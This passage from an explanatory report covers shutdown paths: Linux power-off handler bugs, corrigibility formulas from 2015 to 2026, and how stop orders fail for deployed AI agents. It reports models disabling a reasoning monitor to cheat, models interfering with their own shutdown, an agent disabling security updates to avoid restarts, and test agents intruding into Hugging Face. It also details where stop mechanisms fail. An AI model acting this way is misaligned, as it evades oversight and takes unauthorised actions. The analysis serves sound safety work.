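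The fault could sit under a FIXME for so long because an AC100 owner has little reason to unload nvec. Neither Volkovsk nor Hossu cited a machine that had lost the ability to power off this way. Carpenter also said that both unloading and powering off need administrator privileges, so someone who runs them at the same moment gets "what you deserve". This is a fair answer to the fear of an attack, because an administrator can already switch the machine off, but it is a weaker answer to accidents. Someone might unload nvec to deal with a faulty touchpad without knowing that the driver also switches the machine off.

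Other maintainers do fix bugs in driver unloading. The power-supply changes that Torvalds merged in August 2026 included many fixes for races during driver removal, several of them in battery-charger drivers that used freed memory after being removed.

Carpenter's second point is stronger. A list of the kind he described had existed since 2022 and used priorities to choose between handlers, but nvec didn't use it. Moving A and B to that list would preserve A's handler, which checks in B can't do with a single pointer. The two-line repair was still worth making, since it took almost no effort and nobody was offering to convert nvec. But repairing each such driver separately will take much more time than the result justifies.

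### A handler that waits for a stopped service

Converting nvec would not be enough to make it power off reliably. In July 2026, Dixit, in *[PATCH] staging*, described a fault in the power-off function itself. The function puts its final message to the embedded controller in a work queue, a kernel service that runs small jobs a little later, and returns before the message is sent. During a shutdown the kernel may already have frozen its work queues, in which case the message is never sent and the machine hangs with its power on.

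Every ownership check would pass on such a machine. The driver is loaded, the pointer holds the right address, and the kernel calls the right function. But the function fails because it relies on a service that stopped earlier in the same shutdown.

Dixit's patch called the sending function directly, without waiting for the queue. He had compiled the patch but not run it, and Carpenter had asked him to state this openly. Carpenter also remarked that people commonly ask an AI to fix items from a driver's to-do list. The item here was a request to "add atomic ops", which Carpenter found vague.

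Marc Dietrich had written that item. Dietrich (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] staging* agreed that frozen work queues were a problem, but answered that the patch "still won't work". The message travels over I2C, a simple connection between chips, and nvec relies on interrupts to move it. Interrupts may be off at the end of a shutdown, so a message that skips the queue can still fail during the transfer. By "atomic ops" he meant transfers that use polling, in which the processor repeatedly checks whether the hardware is ready. He wrote that nobody could test Dixit's change until the driver had these.

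He also noted that, just before sending the final message, nvec tells the controller to stop sending events, and that this request has the same problem. He wanted to move it to the preparation phase of the shutdown. His advice closely fits the stages of Osipenko's interface. One handler would switch off the events while the kernel can still sleep, and a second would send the power-off message by polling. If a developer only registered the existing function on the new list, the fault would remain.

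Dixit's patch dealt with the dependency on the work queue, but Dietrich, who knew the hardware, had to point out the dependency on interrupts. As with the C201 Chromebook, the important test is whether the machine loses power.

### Four ownership practices compared

A guarded clear and device-managed registration both allow a driver to be removed, and are meant to limit the damage. The alternative is to prevent removal, either by keeping the driver's module in memory or by building the handler into the kernel.

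The Linux kernel keeps a reference count of each module's users and normally refuses to unload a module while that count is above zero. The code that registers power-off handlers could raise the count for each driver on its list. `rmmod` would then report that the module was in use, so the administrator would learn of the dependency before breaking it.

It is hard to decide when to lower the count. Drivers usually unregister their handlers in their removal code, which `rmmod` cannot start while the count is above zero. A driver that held itself in memory this way would stay loaded until the machine restarted, unless its author provided a separate command to give up the power-off role. That might be what the owner of a production server wants, but it would annoy a developer who reloads the driver repeatedly during the day.

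A built-in handler is part of the kernel, so it has no module to unload. Gilbert argued that machine-specific handlers already behave like this, because the kernel chooses the platform when it starts and keeps it until the next restart. Building them in would use more memory, because a general-purpose kernel would have to include the handlers for every board it supports. Replacing a faulty handler would normally require a new kernel and a restart.

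Neither of these keeps a driver attached to its device. An administrator can usually detach a driver while its code stays in memory, and this runs the driver's removal code. Detaching a built-in nvec would therefore still clear the pointer if it held nvec's function. A driver's author can disable manual detaching, and a power-off driver that must stay attached also needs that setting.

| Practice | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
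|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded clear | Erasing another driver's handler on leaving | An overwritten handler stays lost; races remain | Two lines in every driver |
| Device-managed registration on the list | Losing other handlers; leaving a dangling entry after removal | The last handler can leave without a warning | Converting and testing each driver |
| Holding the module in memory | Ordinary unloading of code that the stop needs | Someone detaches the device | No reloading without a separate release step |
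| Building the handler in | Any unloading of the handler's code | Someone detaches the device | Memory; a restart for each replacement |

For most drivers, device-managed registration is the best choice, because it protects the other handlers and requires the least attention from the driver's author. A machine with only one way to cut its power needs further protection, because removing that driver empties the list. Its owner can build the driver into the kernel and disable detaching. An owner who cannot rebuild the kernel can set `kernel.modules_disabled`, which blocks all module loading and unloading until the next restart. The owner must wait until every needed driver has loaded before setting it, because even the administrator cannot reverse it without restarting.

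## Theories of an AI system that preserves its own off switch, 2015 to 2026

In the cases so far, people made the changes that broke a shutdown path. An AI system that edits its own software, or writes software for other machines, can make such a change itself. It may delete a stop routine while tidying its code, or build a second system without one. Since 2015 researchers have tried to work out what goals would lead such a system to keep its off switch working. The best-known early formula removes any reason to fight over the switch, but also any reason to maintain it. A 2025 proposal ranks access to the switch above the system's task, but its formula penalises repairing a broken switch.

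### The requirements of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They set out four minimum requirements:

- The system must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tell the programmers.
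- It must preserve their ability to correct or stop it, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

A programmer can easily make a simple program stop at the press of a button. "Corrigibility" (2015) argues that the difficulty begins when a system is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code or building new agents without shutdown buttons.

The mathematics of Soares and colleagues covers a smaller problem that leaves out the duty to repair a broken shutdown button. It describes a system by its utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. The system picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function under which the system shuts down when someone presses the button, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, builds other agents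 only if they also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise does its normal task. Later authors mostly started from this list of requirements.

### A correction that cancels the button

The obvious design scores the system on its task until someone presses the shutdown button, and on shutting down after that. If shutting down scores lower than working, the system gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If shutting down scores higher, the system gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing enough harm to alarm its programmers.

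Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a similar conflict, in which a guard sits with a finger on a detonator in case an AI turns against people. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong's remedy was to make the AI indifferent to the outcome. Soares and colleagues turned this into a formula:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

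U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here a is the system's action before anyone decides about the button, U_N is the score for the normal task, U_S is the score for shutting down, and E is the expected value in the stated case. The correction f adds the score the system would have expected without a press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is then E[U_N | no press; a] whether or not the button is pressed. The probability of a press does not affect this total, so the system will not give up even a tiny amount of expected score to change that probability.

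The system still obeys the button because, once someone has pressed it, f is a fixed number and the system can raise its score only by doing well on U_S, which means shutting down.

### Why the system skips the maintenance

Suppose the system can earn 100 units from its task, and maintaining the button reduces that by 1. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 if the system has maintained it, because everything stops, and −1,000 if it hasn't, because some of the system's machinery keeps running.

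| | Maintain the button | Skip the maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Total if nobody presses (U_N) | 99 | 100 |
| U_S if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction f | 99 − 0 = 99 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The system scores 1 unit more by skipping the maintenance, whether or not anyone presses the button. Making the failed shutdown a thousand times worse doesn't change this advantage, because the correction grows by the same amount. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the system takes such a gain however small it is and however much damage this does to the shutdown.

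Without the correction, the system in this example would maintain the button but resist letting anyone press it. With a 10% chance of a press, the expected value of maintaining the button is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 0 = 89.1 units, and that of neglecting it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. But if the system could keep everyone away from the button by giving up 1 unit, it would get 99 units and would not need to maintain the button.

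A system that is indifferent to being shut down has no reason to sabotage its off switch, but it will still dismantle the switch if using the parts saves effort elsewhere. The loss would then be a by-product of other work, as with most of the shutdown paths lost in Linux.

The same reasoning applies to anything the system builds. Soares and colleagues imagine it running a construction project and writing the software that controls the heavy machinery. Making the machines halt safely when someone presses the button takes time and computing power, and the system gains nothing from it, so it leaves the feature out. It would likewise leave safe shutdown out of new processes and changes to its own code.

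Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim of this research as an AI that wants to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself. The 2015 formula does not achieve this, and adjusting f cannot help, because Soares and colleagues wanted the system to act exactly like one that maximises U_N until someone presses the button, and such a system spends no resources on a button. They mention that another version of indifference, by Armstrong, avoids this failure but makes the system act as if it held false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

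They found a second fault, which affects automatic stops. Suppose a coin toss will earn the system 10 units on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. If the system instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula values the plan at 10. The system also gains by removing an arm that presses the button on heads. It could therefore gain by removing a protective trip that acts when output is unusually high, if U_N rewards high output.

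Requiring a system to preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs" would not work either. Soares and colleagues point out that it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it still could. They leave open how many resources a system should devote to this. Two of them, Soares and Yudkowsky, were still pessimistic when they published a book on AI risk years later. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces some of the book's online material, including a section titled "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'".

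### Other ways to give the switch a value

One alternative treats the switch as a source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a system is unsure of its true objective and takes a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad. Such a system would spend 1 unit on maintaining the switch if it expected the information to be worth more than that. But if it can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and decide for itself.

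In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose a system whose goal is to be shut down. Such a system would have a reason to keep its switch working, but it would also have a reason to manipulate people into using it, as Soares and colleagues had warned. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is less serious than it seems.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer that can be added to any utility function, and proves that the layer works as intended in a large class of "non-hostile universes". The system also has an incentive to protect key elements of the layer. This comes closer to the 2015 requirement than indifference does. In a hostile environment, outside forces may still be strong enough to break the layer.

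*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) first lets the system refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent updates in other ways. The method then scores each action as if the system had refused the update, and adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting. In one example, a simulated agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown. Under the new scoring, it walks straight across and accepts any shutdown instead of detouring to a button that disables the trigger.

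In the maintenance example, this method scores upkeep at 99 + δ and neglect at 100 + δ. Both scores assume that no shutdown takes effect, so a working switch does not raise them, and the system again skips the maintenance. Hudson acknowledges that a system may prevent its own shutdown as an unintended side effect, and suggests that separate research on cautious behaviour might help. He also advises building the update channel so that disrupting it always lowers the system's score, because the method does not discourage disruption that leaves the score unchanged.

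### Nayebi's separate term for the switch

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaced the single score with five terms in order of importance.

| Rank | Term | What earns the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | Proposing an action and waiting for a person's approval |
| 2 | Switch access | Leaving the chance that the switch works unchanged |
| 3 | Truthfulness | Sending no false messages |
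| 4 | Low impact | Leaving other future options unchanged |
| 5 | Task | Doing the ordinary job well |

The system maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the U's are the terms and the weights α decrease from first to last. The gaps between the weights must be large enough. For example, α₁ must exceed α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, where B is the largest possible task score, so that no success at the task can make up for acting without approval. The task score must be capped because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty, as Nayebi argued in a talk in January 2026.

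The basic theorem concerns a one-round game. The system can turn itself off, propose an action and wait, or act at once, which in this game also disables the switch. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Nayebi proves that, however the person behaves, the system's best policy is to always wait, leave access to the switch unchanged, tell no lies, have the least possible impact and, within those limits, do its task as well as it can.

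The proof barely depends on the term that penalises disabling the switch. Nayebi shows that the system always waits, then assumes that waiting never disables the switch, so there is nothing to penalise. That assumption excludes a switch that wears out while the system waits. It also excludes an approved action that breaks the switch as a side effect, as happened when Knight Capital's programmers moved Power Peg's counter.

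The term's formula can still be applied to such cases. In July 2025 it was

U₂ = −|P(switch works before the action) − P(switch works after it)|.

In the February 2026 workshop version, Nayebi changed the penalty to the difference between what happens after the action and what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Suppose a switch works with probability 0.99 now, and wear will reduce this to 0.90 unless someone maintains it.

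| What the system does | P(switch works) afterwards | Penalty, July 2025 | Penalty, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintains the switch | 0.99 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Destroys the switch | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Suppose the switch has a weight of 6 and the task a weight of 1, and completing all 100 task units gives a task score of 1. Under the 2025 formula, neglecting the switch adds 0.01 to the system's score and subtracts 6 × 0.09 = 0.54, so the system maintains the switch. This is a clear improvement on indifference. The 2026 formula instead subtracts the 0.54 for maintaining the switch, so the system lets it decay. The newer comparison has the advantage of not penalising the system for wear it did not cause, but it penalises the system for preventing that wear.

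Both versions discourage repair. If the switch is already broken, fixing it raises the probability from 0 to 1, which incurs the term's largest possible penalty, while leaving it broken incurs none. The truthfulness term does not make the system report the fault either, because staying silent is not lying. Nayebi notes that true messages can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact term to prevent harm from this. That term also penalises changes in either direction.

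A designer could instead reward the probability that the switch works. With the same weights, the system would then give up 1 of its 100 task units for any increase in that probability greater than about 0.17 percentage points. This would settle how much a system should give up for its switch, but someone would have to choose how much task performance to trade for a given improvement, and Nayebi's proofs cover a different formula. Repair has had little attention elsewhere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) quotes the duties to repair and preserve, then addresses a narrower problem about how systems respond to shutdown requests.

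### What the proofs allow for

Nayebi also proves a version for terms that a system has learned imperfectly. For example, the weights might be 8, 6, 5, 3 and 1, with a task score of at most 1 and a low-impact penalty of either 0 or 1. If the learned total is never wrong by more than 0.01, and the system's choices fall short of the best policy by at most 0.01, the probability that the system acts without approval, lies or causes a high impact is at most 11%. Smaller errors reduce this limit in proportion.

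The results are much weaker over many steps. They depend on a discount factor γ, the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Once γ is one half or more, a designer cannot reach the safety margins the proof needs by adjusting the weights. At one half, a reward ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value, so an agent that plans long tasks needs a γ much closer to 1. For that range, Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards but does not work out the resulting guarantee. Even with γ at one quarter, the limit on the failure probability over ten steps contains a factor of about 350,000, so it is informative only if the errors are very small.

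Nayebi shows that a fully corrigible system can do harm if its overseer approves everything. The proof that people benefit on balance assumes that the overseer switches the system off whenever that is the better choice. Since the system asks for approval at every step, this demands a lot of the overseer, especially given HSE's figures for operator error.

Nayebi lists further limits. Existing measures of truthfulness and impact work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but agents that use tools for hours will need richer data. Designers have to set the gaps between the weights by hand, and the low-impact term does not yet cover robot control or writing code.

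### Systems that build or start other systems

In Nayebi's multi-step game, the system can start a new agent, but the new agent has the same five terms by definition, so the heavy machinery problem cannot arise. The February 2026 version also penalizes the system for changing its own terms or weights.

An attacker might still overwrite the terms. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. Someone could build an agent that breaks the rules exactly when a given program finishes running, so a perfect checker could also predict which programs finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi recommends repeating such audits. Like a proof test, each audit covers only the version tested, and only for as long as the test ran.

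Hudson does not assume that new agents inherit corrigibility from the system that creates them. An extension of the method penalizes the system for creating any agent that is not corrigible, or whose own creations would not be. The penalty exceeds anything the system could gain from the action. This works if the designer has a complete list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition to future work. For the near term, Hudson suggests counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would not include a script that restarts a job every night, though such a script can keep work going after the system that wrote it has stopped.

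*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a controller for stopping work that an agent has delegated to another agent, scheduled for later or launched as an independent program. Stopping the agent itself might not end this work and could set off more activity. The controller uses records of the work, which the agents must not be able to alter, to cancel tasks, disable schedules and withdraw access. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work as well, and it cannot necessarily undo what an agent has already done to somebody else's system.

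This approach does not depend on the agent's goals, so it avoids the weakness in how both Nayebi and Hudson treat successors. However, a program that was never entered in the records survives the shutdown.

### Models without a written utility function

The main objection to all these theories is that nobody writes a utility function for a modern language model. Developers train the model on text and then on rewards for good answers. What it has learned is spread over billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of goals, so an engineer cannot add a correction f or a switch term by writing a line of code.

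Soares and colleagues largely conceded this in advance. They called their formulas toy models and thought the eventual framework would quite likely look nothing like theirs.

Nayebi answers that developers can measure each term separately. For deference, for example, they could use the probability that a model produces the token that ends its output, and for switch access, an estimate of how the model's actions affect the chance of reaching a shutdown. That would leave the ordinary problem of learning these measures accurately. But the guarantee requires a limit on error that holds in every possible situation, including those the training data never covered. Broken off switches are rare, so the data on them are likely to be thin. The guarantee also requires knowing how far the model falls short of the best possible policy, which nobody can calculate for a large language model. *Can We Stop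 Malicious AI?* (2025) similarly objects that the formal work, including Nayebi's, provides no way to measure whether a particular language-model agent is corrigible.

Hudson's better answer is that the method needs only a reward. Even if a trained model does not pursue any goal in the strict sense, training would always reward it more for accepting an update than for refusing one, and would never reinforce accepting a loss to avoid one. *The Veto Variable* reports a similar argument by Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference could make it a stable habit, but replies that the habit may fail in situations unlike those in training.

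Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it found that they intended to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt instead gave them the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, although they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases. This is good evidence that a changed goal can affect real models, but Hudson changed the goal only in the prompt and has not yet tried it in training. The test also measured only whether models left a working monitor alone, so the results don't show whether they would repair a broken one.

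The objection therefore rules out the guarantees, but the analysis of incentives is still useful. If training rewards finished tasks and is neutral about the off switch, it gives a model no more reason to spend effort on the switch than the 2015 formula did. Developers who want a model to report or repair a broken switch would have to reward that behaviour directly, then test it by breaking a switch without telling the model.

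## Stopping deployed AI agents after their software has changed, 2025 and 2026

Most companies that use AI agents did not train the model, so they cannot choose what its training rewards. They have to stop their agents through the software and machines around the model. Several teams, often from several companies, maintain those parts and upgrade them at different times. An upgrade can prevent the stop command from reaching agents while their normal work continues.

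### From the stop command to the power supply

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software that passes messages between the model and its tools. In an agent that processes invoices, the harness sends the model an invoice, receives a reply such as "look up this supplier", runs the search and sends back the result. The harness repeats these steps until the task is finished. An orchestrator starts and restarts programs across many machines and chooses which machine each one runs on. It can keep dozens of harnesses running.

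The table shows the path of a stop order through a typical deployment. The owners vary by company, and the changes are examples of ordinary maintenance.

| Link | Its part in a stop | Usual owner | Routine change that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | Starts the stop | Operations staff | A new login system leaves the night shift without permission |
| Stop service | Finds the agents and orders them to stop | Internal platform team | Someone moves the agents to a group it does not search |
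| Harness | Ends the agent's loop | The agent's developers or a vendor | A new version ignores the old stop message |
| Orchestrator | Ends the program and starts no replacement | Platform team or cloud provider | A deployment tool restores the old number of copies |
| Credentials | Give access to other systems until someone revokes them | Security team and each outside service | A developer adds a second key that nobody records |
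| Network access | Carries the agent's messages until someone blocks it | Network team | The agents move to addresses outside the block |
| Model server | Can refuse the agent's requests | AI company or cloud provider | A developer adds a second provider as a backup |
| Machine power | Keeps the program running until someone cuts it | Data-centre operator | The agents move to another site |

An orderly stop uses the first four links in sequence. The other four give staff separate ways to stop an agent, or at least its effects, when the orderly stop fails. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that whoever has technical control of a kill switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Before ordering a stop, staff need to know where the incident comes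 from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify the result.

Blocking a model does not always stop the agents that use it. The law professor Thinh Nguyen, quoted by USA Today, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and script. If one company's model stops responding, the harness can send the same requests to another company's model. Developers often add a second provider so that an outage at the first does not interrupt their work, and after that change, blocking the first provider no longer stops the agents. Nguyen adds that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, so only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agents stop. That may be true of a harness that somebody is hiding, but a company can keep a record of where its own harnesses run.

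Credentials are the keys and logged-in sessions that give an agent access to other systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, in guidance written with five other government agencies, warns against checking permissions only at start-up instead of at each action, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. This design also makes an agent harder to stop. If a payment system checks an agent's key only when the agent connects in the morning, revoking the key that afternoon has no effect until the agent reconnects. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, and these may have their own credentials.

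Other systems may continue work that an agent started, even after the agent has stopped completely. If an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system, as in an example from Gulf News, staff have to check whether the payment is pending or complete. Staff who see no activity on a dashboard may think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

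### How Kubernetes ends a program and why it starts another

Kubernetes is a widely used orchestrator. It runs programs in pods, small units that hold one or more containers. When someone deletes a pod, three things happen:

1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating and starts a countdown, known as the grace period. It lasts 30 seconds unless someone has set another length.
2. The main process in each container receives a termination signal, SIGTERM. A well-written program saves its work and exits, but a program can also ignore this signal.
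3. When the countdown ends, Kubernetes has any remaining process killed with a second signal, SIGKILL, which a program cannot ignore.

Ordinary changes can interfere with this sequence. If a developer starts the harness from a shell script, the shell may not pass SIGTERM on, so the harness keeps running until the forced kill and saves nothing. A developer may also raise the grace period to an hour so that agents can finish long tasks. A stop that used to take at most 30 seconds can then take an hour, unless the person who deletes the pod knows to specify a shorter period.

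A stop order also cannot reach a machine that has lost contact with the orchestrator. Staff can force the deletion, but this only removes the pod from Kubernetes's records without waiting for confirmation that the program has ended. The pod no longer appears in the list of pods, but the command-line tool, kubectl, warns that the program may continue to run indefinitely.

Deleting pods is usually not enough in any case. An administrator normally declares a target, such as 20 copies of the invoice agent, and a controller repeatedly compares the target with what is running:

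```
repeat:
    running = number of live pods that carry the group's label
    if running < target:  start (target - running) new pods
    if running > target:  delete (running - target) pods
```

If an operator deletes all 20 pods, the controller starts 20 more to meet its target of 20. This feature is meant to replace pods lost when programs crash or machines fail, but it also replaces pods deleted in an emergency stop. To keep the agents stopped, the operator has to set the target to zero.

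Some companies run another program that compares the target with a configuration file stored elsewhere and resets the target if the two differ. This program would change the zero back to 20, so the operator has to pause it too or edit the file. A team that installs such a program to prevent accidental changes may not realize that it will also undo an emergency stop.

### A hypothetical upgrade that hides 20 agents

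Suppose a company runs 20 invoice agents in a group named `invoices-v1`. Its stop service searches for the agents in that group and stops them one by one:

```
agents = find(group = "invoices-v1")
for each agent in agents:
    stop(agent)
    if agent is still running: report "FAILED" and exit
report "All agents stopped"
```

During an upgrade, the platform team moves the agents to a new group, `invoices-v2`, but does not update the stop service. A month later, the agents start paying the wrong suppliers, and an operator orders a stop. The service still searches the old group and finds no agents, so it makes no stop attempts and gets no errors. It reports "All agents stopped" while 20 agents continue to pay invoices.

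The report is accurate only for the agents the service found, and it found none. Real tools can mislead a script in the same way. If someone uses kubectl to delete all pods with a certain label and no pod has that label, kubectl prints "No resources found" but exits with the success code. A script that checks only the exit code will treat the stop as successful.

A test for an empty list would catch this case, but it would miss a partial move. If 17 agents had moved and three had not, the service would stop three and report success. To report "Stopped 3 of 20" instead, the service needs an expected number from an independent source, such as the model server's count of agents that made requests in the last few minutes.

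The Linux and industrial cases suggest five measures, which would have had different effects here.

| Measure | Applied to the 20 agents | Effect on this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Each agent reports to the stop service when it starts | Prevents it, unless the upgrade also drops the registration step |
| Ownership | The stop service's team must approve a change of group | Catches it if someone has recorded that the stop depends on the group name |
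| Locking | A stop and an upgrade cannot change the agents at the same time | None, because the upgrade finished a month earlier |
| Independent fallback | A second team can revoke the agents' credentials | Limits the harm, but does not reveal the fault in advance |
| Stop test after each change | Staff order a stop in the new group and check the agents | Reveals it on the day of the upgrade |

Registration works better if something visibly fails without it. The company could issue credentials only to agents that have registered with the stop service. If the upgrade dropped the registration step, the agents could not open any invoices, and the team would notice within minutes rather than when it next tried to stop an agent.

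In Linux, ownership determines which driver may clear a handler. A similar rule here would prevent any team from retiring or renaming a group while the stop service still refers to it. The check should be automatic if possible, because a human reviewer would have to remember that another team's emergency tool uses a name from the configuration being changed. Knight Capital's programmers missed a similar connection in 2005 when they moved Power Peg's counter.

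Locking would matter if the operator ordered the stop partway through the upgrade, with 12 agents moved and eight still in the old group. The stop service would stop the eight, and the upgrade script might then start eight replacements in the new group. But the stop should not have to wait for the upgrade to release a lock, because a crashed upgrade may never release it. Roeck left his handler list unlocked during power-off for a similar reason. It is safer for the stop service to first set a flag that forbids new agents, which every upgrade script must check before starting one. The service then searches all groups repeatedly until it finds no agents running.

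The fallback needs to work without the group name that the main stop uses. Kubernetes can block a pod's network traffic, but its network rules also select pods by their labels. If the emergency rule applies to `invoices-v1` and an upgrade changes that label, neither the stop nor the fallback will reach the upgraded pods. Revoking credentials issued separately to each agent would avoid this problem.

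The stop test is the most reliable of the five measures because it does not require anyone to have foreseen the fault. The team has to run it after the move. If they used the stop service to shut down the old agents at the start of the upgrade, the test would pass because those agents would still be in the old group. The team should also confirm the result without relying on the stop service, for example by checking that the model server receives no more requests from the agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a similar exercise, called a stand-down drill, which checks that agents told to stop can no longer access systems and are no longer doing anything. The drill tests agents while they work as a team. Testing one agent at a time could miss a job that it had handed to another.

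For 20 invoice agents, such a test might lose a few minutes' work, and an upgrade often interrupts them anyway. A hospital or power company may not be able to accept even that interruption. It could test one harmless agent in the new group after each upgrade and run the full test only during a quiet period. The single-agent test would have caught this fault.

### A lease that expires after 60 seconds

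The company could instead give each agent a 60-second lease, which is temporary permission to run. Each agent requests a renewal from the stop service every 20 seconds. If the service disappears, the agents stop within a minute. An operator can also stop them by setting the service to refuse renewals.

Whether this would have helped in the example depends on how the service grants renewals. If it renews leases only for agents in groups it recognizes, the 20 agents would have stopped within a minute of moving to the new group, and the team would have found the fault at once. If it renews the lease of any agent that requests it, the agents would have kept running, and an order to refuse renewals for `invoices-v1` would not have stopped any of them.

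Refusing to renew an agent's lease stops the agent slowly. When the operator gives the order, each lease has 40 to 60 seconds left, 50 on average. If each of the 20 agents acts once every five seconds, they will take about 200 more actions before they stop. The service should therefore also send a direct stop order, and rely on lease expiry to stop any agents that the direct order does not reach.

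The main drawback is that a fault in the stop service now stops every agent. If the service is available 99.9% of the time and each outage lasts ten minutes, there will be about 53 outages a year, which will stop all the agents for a total of about eight hours. A 20-minute lease renewed every minute would outlast these outages, but an agent that missed the direct order to stop could then keep working for up to 20 minutes. The right lease length depends on whether more damage would come from losing the agents unnecessarily for a few minutes or from letting an agent run for a few minutes after it should have stopped.

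Kubernetes uses short leases for some of its own controllers. When several copies of a controller run for reliability, only the one holding the lease acts. By default, the lease lasts 15 seconds, and the holder stops acting if it has failed to renew the lease for 10 seconds. The five-second difference makes it unlikely that two copies will act at once.

For agents, the nearest common equivalent is a credential that expires. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends these "time-bound credentials", which cloud services offer. They can cut off an agent's access without its cooperation, provided the system it connects to checks them at each request and the issuer stops renewing them when someone orders a stop. If a program renews them automatically for as long as the agent exists, the expiry protects only against stolen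 credentials.

A separate gateway that all the agent's tool requests must pass through is a better place to check the lease than the harness, because the gateway can block an expired agent even if the harness keeps running. A later version of the harness might also omit the check. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown, so an agent should not control the component that stops it.

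Stopping an agent at an arbitrary moment can also leave a task half finished, for example with a payment made but not recorded. The shutdown needs to bring the agent to a safe state, just as a chemical process may need cooling after it is shut down. The gateway could refuse new payments but still let the harness record those already made.

### Who may order a stop

On 1 May 2026, the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and another American agency released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It describes an agent that disables security updates to avoid restarts, because any stop conflicts with its goal of keeping a system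 running as much as possible.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies behind the guidance, published a summary of it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asks teams to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents, and who can stop it. The NCSC also says an organisation should not yet deploy an agent whose actions it cannot understand, monitor or contain.

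The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately and, if necessary, restrict network access and communication with the model's infrastructure. These restrictions cover cases where an agent's harness no longer responds. For higher-risk activity, the NCSC wants named people to be responsible for the agents' operation, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene. It also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent software, and recommends keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model server separate where possible.

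The August advice recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. A company that does this can shut out one agent without affecting the rest. The NCSC also counts an agent's keys, access grants and open sessions towards the damage it could do, and staff have to revoke all of these when they stop the agent. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* quotes Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx as saying that someone must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". The NCSC's advice is provisional, and formal guidance will replace it.

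Problems can remain even after a company names a person to make shutdown decisions. When a company buys software with a built-in agent, both the vendor and the company's head of IT may expect to make the decision, according to IT Brew. In the invoice example, the operator had the authority to stop the agents and used it promptly, but the order did not reach them.

### OpenAI's decisions before and after the July 2026 intrusion

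Staff may also decide not to stop a system even when they can. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes an earlier opportunity to stop the tests.

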